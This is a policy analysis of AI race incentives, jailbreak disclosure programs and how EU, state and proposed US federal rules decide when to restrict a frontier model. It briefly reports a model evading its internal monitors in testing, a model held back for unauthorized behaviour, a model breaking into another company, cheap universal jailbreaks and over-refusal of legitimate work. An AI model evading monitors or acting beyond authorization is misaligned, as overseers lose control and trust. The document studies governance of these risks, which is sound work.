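The incentives so far concern models that are finished or nearly finished, but developers also decide how much care to take while they race to build the next one. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives the best-known formal model of this race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the team's safety level.

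The result depends partly on enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing to a competitor whose AI turns out safe. At 0 it doesn't mind at all, and at 1 it finds this as bad as a disaster. If the teams know each other's skill, the leader can afford a safety level of

lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If it chose anything safer, the second team would cut its own safety and overtake it. Halving the enmity raises the leader's safety to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%.

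In this model, restricting only the leader can backfire. With an enmity of 1, a restriction that cuts the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1 also lowers its safety level to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster to 90%. A minimum safety level for every team works much better. If the minimum is 0.5, the second team can't cut safety as far, so a leader with its original advantage can raise its own level to 0.8. An absolute threshold can provide such a minimum, unlike a baseline that follows the least careful competitor.

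Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Regulators need public comparisons of companies to apply a relative rule. So they may do better to publish how strong each company's safeguards are than how close each company is to its next breakthrough.

The model assumes one race with one winner and leaves out customers who prefer a secure product. It also suits decisions about training better than decisions about safeguards on a finished model. But Anthropic and OpenAI describe their own positions in similar terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't slow the frontier on its own, and that its business will lose to competitors unless AI takes over improving AI. OpenAI also argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, according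 to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. Both companies have an interest in this view because it excuses them from stopping first.

### What developers changed after June 2026

Anthropic's response is the easiest to trace to the order. Besides the stricter classifier, Anthropic announced a public program for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. The program pays nothing, but researchers don't have to sign a nondisclosure agreement. They may warn other affected companies and publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's program for chemical and biological jailbreaks kept its secrecy rules. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the size of the risk, and the timing supports their explanation.

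OpenAI made more changes, but they are harder to attribute to the order. It launched GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26 with what *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) calls its "most robust safety stack to date". It had spent several weeks attacking and strengthening those safeguards, so at least some of the work probably began before the order. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the program permanent, though still private. These changes may show a greater interest in finding flaws, but the program covers biology, while the June dispute was about hacking.

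OpenAI reported on September 1 that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the tests, and a higher refusal rate can include more refusals of legitimate work. The company warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it intended in the long run, and it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

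OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and did not restart its largest training run until August 28. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that later that autumn OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The problem was unauthorized behavior by the model, not a jailbreak. OpenAI tested its own model and accepted the result, which suggests that developers under an absolute bar don't always avoid tests or dispute the results, though OpenAI had set this bar itself and could have changed it.

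OpenAI said it slowed down because of Astra's hacking ability and the Hugging Face break-in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) links the company's wider monitoring of its models to the same incident. The June order may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI's own model had just broken into another company, which was reason enough to be more careful. No similar developer was unaffected by both events, so there is nothing to compare OpenAI with.

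There is little sign so far that the order frightened these companies into hiding bad news. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, disclosed that the model could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to try, which a regulator could have used as a reason to restrict Astra. But disclosures like this can't show whether companies chose not to look for other flaws.

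The evidence of any effect on the weakest models is weaker. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* cites a June report that officials were unlikely to extend the restriction to other developers. A competitor who believed this had little reason to fix its own models. In July, FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to Grok 4.5 would cost an attacker $24.

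## How current laws and bills write the trigger

When officials acted against Fable 5, no US statute set a safety limit for frontier models, so they used export controls. The European Union had passed a law that lets regulators withdraw a model, but they could not enforce it until that August. Members of Congress have since proposed several bills that would give regulators similar powers. The EU law and the bills differ in what a regulator must find before it acts, and in whether a developer can use a competitor's model as an excuse.

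### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice, the Act ties this risk to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. This relative definition only determines which models the duties apply to and sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

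The words "match or exceed" also prevent developers from using the common excuse that competitors' models already pose the same risk. Suppose developers A, B and C sell the most advanced models, all equally capable. Under a marginal-risk test, C could say that its model adds nothing to what attackers can already get from A and B. The Act's duties would still apply to all three developers, because each model matches the most advanced ones.

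A definition that follows the frontier may stop covering an older model when a much stronger one comes out, even though the older model is as dangerous as before. The Act partly prevents this by presuming that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meets the definition. The chairs assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that a threshold set when only a handful of models met it might soon stop working as intended.

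The Act requires these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, mostly leaves that decision to them. Each developer sets its own acceptance criteria in advance, usually as tiers of measurable capability, and adds a safety margin. It commits to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable under those criteria. This is an absolute threshold, but because each developer chooses its own, one developer could pass and another fail with identical models.

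The Code also contains a state-of-the-art standard. According to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), appropriate measures will often require developers to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. In the notation used earlier, a developer falls short when

*s* < *S* and it has not ruled out the risk

Unlike a pure state-of-the-art standard, the Code would allow a model with weak safeguards if the model could do little harm. But the passage comes from the principles that introduce the Code's commitments, and "will often require" is weaker than "must", so a developer could argue that its case is an exception.

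#### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Under the Code, the developer of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The developer may also skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

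This resembles the American route for medical devices, where regulators could clear a new hip implant because it was similar to an older one. The Code has two protections that the device route lacked. The existing model must generally have already been shown to comply with the Code. The developer must also know the existing model's design and safeguards well enough to compare them, which in practice usually limits comparisons to its own models. Anthropic could compare a new Claude model with an older one, but it would struggle to compare it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

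The comparison relies heavily on benchmark scores, which are weak evidence of whether a model can be jailbroken. Two models can score the same on a test of hacking skill even though one complies with a prompt that the other refuses. If someone finds a flaw in the older model, the regulator should therefore test the newer one for it right away, because the newer model may never have had an outside evaluation.

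#### How the Commission could restrict a model

Under the Act, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A developer that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

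The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Anthropic reached a similar agreement with the Commerce Department on June 30, but its models were offline during most of the talks, whereas the Act allows the dialogue to come before the restriction.

Amazon's report alone would probably not have raised a serious concern at EU level, because Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one exploit in the report. The UK institute's partial progress towards a universal jailbreak would have been a better reason to start an evaluation. The Commission could have evaluated Fable 5 without testing GPT-5.5, because its power to evaluate applies to one model at a time.

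### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's order concerns hacking ability. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials.

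Classifying a model as covered under Trump's executive order does not restrict it. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to trusted partners, and may voluntarily choose those partners together with the government. The order says that nothing in the section authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, but the final text rejects that approach.

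The order therefore sets a capability threshold but doesn't restrict the models that reach it. The threshold also doesn't account for safeguards, so two models that are equally good at hacking get the same label even if anyone can jailbreak one of them and no one can jailbreak the other. When officials wanted to restrict Fable 5 ten days later, the order gave them no power to do so.

Nobody outside the government can tell whether the threshold is fixed or relative, because the benchmarks are classified. Officials' remarks in June put it at the level of Mythos. If they keep it there, it works like a frozen baseline, and more models will cross it each year as the industry catches up. If they instead cover any model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day, as the EU does, the threshold will rise with the frontier. A model with Mythos-level skills would then need government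 attention in 2026 but perhaps not in 2028. That could be sensible if defenders have repaired most of the vulnerable software by then, but comparing models doesn't measure those repairs.

The administration has kept adding its own oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

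### California and New York

California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) rely on disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials the power to take a model offline because it is dangerous.

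The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This threshold was absolute but not numerical. Lawmakers removed this prohibition when they amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for not following its framework, which makes the framework's wording more important. SB 53 doesn't prohibit competitor clauses, so a developer that loosened its safeguards under such a clause might still be following its framework. OpenAI has avoided this question so far by leaving its competitor clause out of the separate policy it wrote to comply with AI laws.

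SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under both state laws the harm must come from a "single incident". Ten separate attacks that each cause $200 million in damage would not count, even though they total $2 billion. The single-incident rule suits bioweapons better than cybercrime, which usually spreads its damage over many victims. SB 53 covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. It therefore doesn't cover a person who uses a jailbroken model to plan a break-in, which is the danger officials described in June.

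SB 53 addresses the excuse that the same help is available elsewhere. It excludes information that people can already find in similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a public list of software vulnerabilities, but not a competitor's chatbot.

The duty to report incidents wouldn't have brought Amazon's finding to light. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws generally require actual harm, such as a death or an injury, before an event counts as a "critical safety incident", except when a model deceives its developer to escape control. A jailbreak that a researcher finds in a test harms nobody, so it generally wouldn't count. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident under the RAISE Act, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while in California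 and under the EU's Code the deadline depends on the incident's severity.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI before it, and Anthropic had circulated a fourth. None is law. All four would let the government block a model, but on different findings:

| Proposal | What permits a block | Who decides | Who tests models |
|---|---|---|---|
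| FRONTIER Act | An "imminent catastrophic risk" (July text) | Commerce Secretary | Licensed private organizations |
| MONITOR Act | The model has no approval for release | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent private organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The model appears unacceptably dangerous, or poses a "serious and immediate danger" in an emergency | Commerce Secretary | Government evaluators inside the companies |
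| Anthropic's draft | An imminent catastrophic risk, proved in court | A judge | Evaluators who need no license |

The AI Kill Switch Act, a fifth and narrower bill, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models. It would also let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). If Congress passed it along with one of the others, two departments could issue emergency orders about the same model.

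#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has two standards for danger.

The ordinary standard applies to "very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A licensed private organization checks whether the developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If *V* is the value of those benefits, in the same units as the risk, a model fails when

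*R* > *V*

This is an absolute standard because it doesn't depend on competitors' models, but the limit is different for each model. Suppose one model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $10 billion, so it passes. A second model with benefits of $5 billion and expected damage of $8 billion fails, although it is less dangerous. Economists would find this reasonable, but a developer has an incentive to estimate the benefits generously, and almost nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

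The private organizations have some reason to be strict, because they can lose their licenses if models they have verified turn out not to meet the standard. The exception is when the organization had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

Under the emergency standard in section 8, the Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a developer's model to address an imminent catastrophic risk, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) summarizes it. The power extends to models that a company uses only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Another LessWrong post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, calls the act "a visibility bill at heart" that now comes with strong enforcement power. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present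 or impending catastrophic risk", which requires the risk, but not the catastrophe, to be present or close. Since a catastrophic risk is itself a "foreseeable and material risk" of great harm, a secretary could argue that any model with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards qualifies from the day of its release. Much would depend on how a court read the definition of imminent risk.

The July text is inconsistent on whether a flaw counts against a model when other models share it. Like SB 53, it excludes information that the public can get from "a source other than a foundation model", so Anthropic couldn't have defended itself by showing that GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities. But the bill counts help with a cyber or biological weapon only if the assistance "is not publicly available", with no exception for AI. A restricted company would argue that anything GPT-5.5 tells its customers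 is publicly available, and the government would reply that the exclusion shows Congress didn't mean to count information from other models. Congress could prevent this dispute by adding five words, "other than from foundation models", to the weapons clause.

Even then the rule would be a little too strict, because it would also ignore open-weight models that people have already downloaded, which no order can take back.

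The July text also limits frontier models to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a number the new office could raise but not lower. Raising it would make sense if computing gets cheaper and harmless models start to exceed it. But if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, the office could not extend the rules to those models without a new law. The bill directs the office to take efficiency gains into account, which is hard to reconcile with its inability to lower the threshold.

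The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three bills in Congress, with no binding federal safety standards. The lack of such standards makes the private organizations' judgment and the emergency power even more important.

#### MONITOR, SAFE and Anthropic's draft

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would shift the burden of proof to developers by requiring approval before they release an advanced model. The government could therefore keep a model off the market without finding anything wrong with it. Hashim and colleagues say that this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. It would also treat developers more equally, provided the conditions are public. If someone discovers a jailbreak after approval, the regulator has to decide whether to reopen one approval or all of them.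 A licensing system that tests each model only once, before release, doesn't settle that question.

The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (so far its only Republican sponsor), would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. This is the clearest absolute bar of the four, though the standards don't exist yet. The bill would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. That limit is relative because it is measured against the developer's own earlier models, but a competitor's carelessness can't loosen it.

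Timing is the draft's main weakness. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to halt models. Until then, the secretary could stop a model without having a published safety standard to judge it by. Anthropic was in roughly that situation on June 12. Congress could avoid this by writing a provisional standard into the law, even a crude one, that lasts until CAISI produces a better one.

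Anthropic's draft goes furthest in the other direction. The Next Web reported that under the version Politico published in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates attacked the draft. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. This is right about the speed of government action, since Lutnick needed only a letter. But today's powers may not be a good standard for comparison, because Congress designed them for exports.

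#### Competitors and appeals

Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills covers who tests models and who can block them, but mentions neither a duty to test competitors' models nor a right of appeal. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "strong government oversight and due process" but don't describe how a developer could challenge an order.

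A developer might get a better appeal than it has now even if a bill doesn't mention appeals. If Congress gives the Commerce Department a new power outside the export-control law and adds no new exemption, developers could use the argument from the microbubble case, that an agency may not treat similar products differently for no reason. The July FRONTIER text would also require the department to propose general rules in public and open them to comment. An appeal still takes time, so under every proposal except Anthropic's the model could be offline before a judge sees the case.

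Regular testing could achieve much of what a specific duty to test competitors' models would. If government evaluators test every frontier model before deployment, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, they will already have comparable results when a report arrives about one of them. But those tests can't include a jailbreak discovered later, so someone would still have to try it on the other models.

### One procedure for every developer

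CNAS's industry-wide tests, Gleave and Barton-Cooper's clearinghouse and a common repair schedule like NHTSA's for Takata airbags would fit together into a procedure with five steps:

1. Whoever finds a serious jailbreak reports it confidentially to a central body.
2. Government testers try it, and variants of it, on all comparable models.
3. Every developer whose model has the flaw gets the same deadline to repair it.
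4. The regulator restricts the models of developers that miss the deadline.
5. The regulator publishes its reasons and the test results, without the prompts.

This would have answered most of Anthropic's complaint. Pieces of it exist in current texts, but they serve other purposes:

| Step | Nearest existing text | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | Incident reports under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the July FRONTIER text | A jailbreak that a researcher finds in a test isn't a reportable incident |
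| Tests of all comparable models | Government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft | They test before deployment |
| Common deadline | Corrective action in the July FRONTIER text | A private organization prescribes it for one developer |
| Restriction | Emergency orders in the July FRONTIER text | They depend on imminent catastrophic risk, whether or not the developer has missed a deadline |
| Published reasons | The July FRONTIER text on changes to coverage | They explain which developers the law covers |

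The first gap is the easiest to close. Congress or a state could add jailbreaks above a certain severity, on a scale such as Anthropic's, to its list of reportable incidents. But agreeing on such definitions can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the "critical" incidents that companies have to report still had no settled definition.

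#### Delay in an emergency

One objection is that the procedure is too slow for a jailbreak that attackers are already using. Testing several models properly might take two weeks, and the time allowed for repairs would add to the delay.

Whether to wait depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a reported jailbreak is really dangerous, *H* the harm per day that an immediate restriction would prevent if it is, and *U* the daily loss to users and the developer while the model is offline. Restricting first is better when

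*pH* > *U*

If one reported flaw in ten is dangerous, the harm has to be more than ten times the loss to justify immediate action. *H* shrinks if attackers can switch to a competitor's model, so immediate action against one developer makes most sense when its model is much more capable than the rest. Officials rarely know *p* or *H* on the first day, but they can at least ask whether the flaw probably gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere.

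A law could allow both speeds by letting the regulator act at once and making the order expire. US federal courts do this with temporary restraining orders. A judge can issue one after hearing only one side, but it expires within 14 days unless the judge finds good cause to extend it. Under a similar limit, the order of June 12 would have lapsed on June 26 unless Lutnick had renewed it and explained why. The regulator would use those two weeks to test the competitors' models.

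Legislators also have to decide what happens to the order if the tests aren't finished in time. If the order lapses, a regulator with too few testers can't keep even a dangerous model offline, but if it continues, the regulator has no reason to hurry. The Institute for Security and Technology found the first problem in a proposed federal scheme that requires CAISI to evaluate models before release but lets developers go ahead if it runs out of time. It wrote that this requirement binds developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. A compromise would be to let the order continue only if the regulator can show a judge partial results that point to a real danger.

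#### Leaks, open models and the meaning of "repaired"

Telling every developer about a jailbreak also increases the number of people who might leak it. A developer that learns of a flaw in a competitor's model could use it in its own advertising or handle it carelessly. The clearinghouse could limit these risks by sending each developer only the prompts that work on its own model, but then developers couldn't look for variants by studying what worked on other models.

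Developers that can meet the deadline will complain, sometimes rightly, that they have to fix a flaw that remains in a free Chinese model the deadline can't cover. If the tests show that such a model gives the same help to anyone who asks, the regulator could record the flaw as minor and set no deadline.

The hardest question is when a flaw counts as repaired. Anthropic's July classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. At exactly 99%, an attacker who tried it 1,000 times would still succeed about ten times. A deadline encourages hasty repairs that get closer to 100% by blocking more harmless requests, so the testers would also have to count how many harmless requests are blocked.

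Equal deadlines can make sure that A, B and C face the same test at the same time, but the regulator still has to choose the threshold for passing it. The threshold could be a fixed success rate for the jailbreak, the rate that competitors have reached, or the rate that the best repair achieves without too many false alarms.
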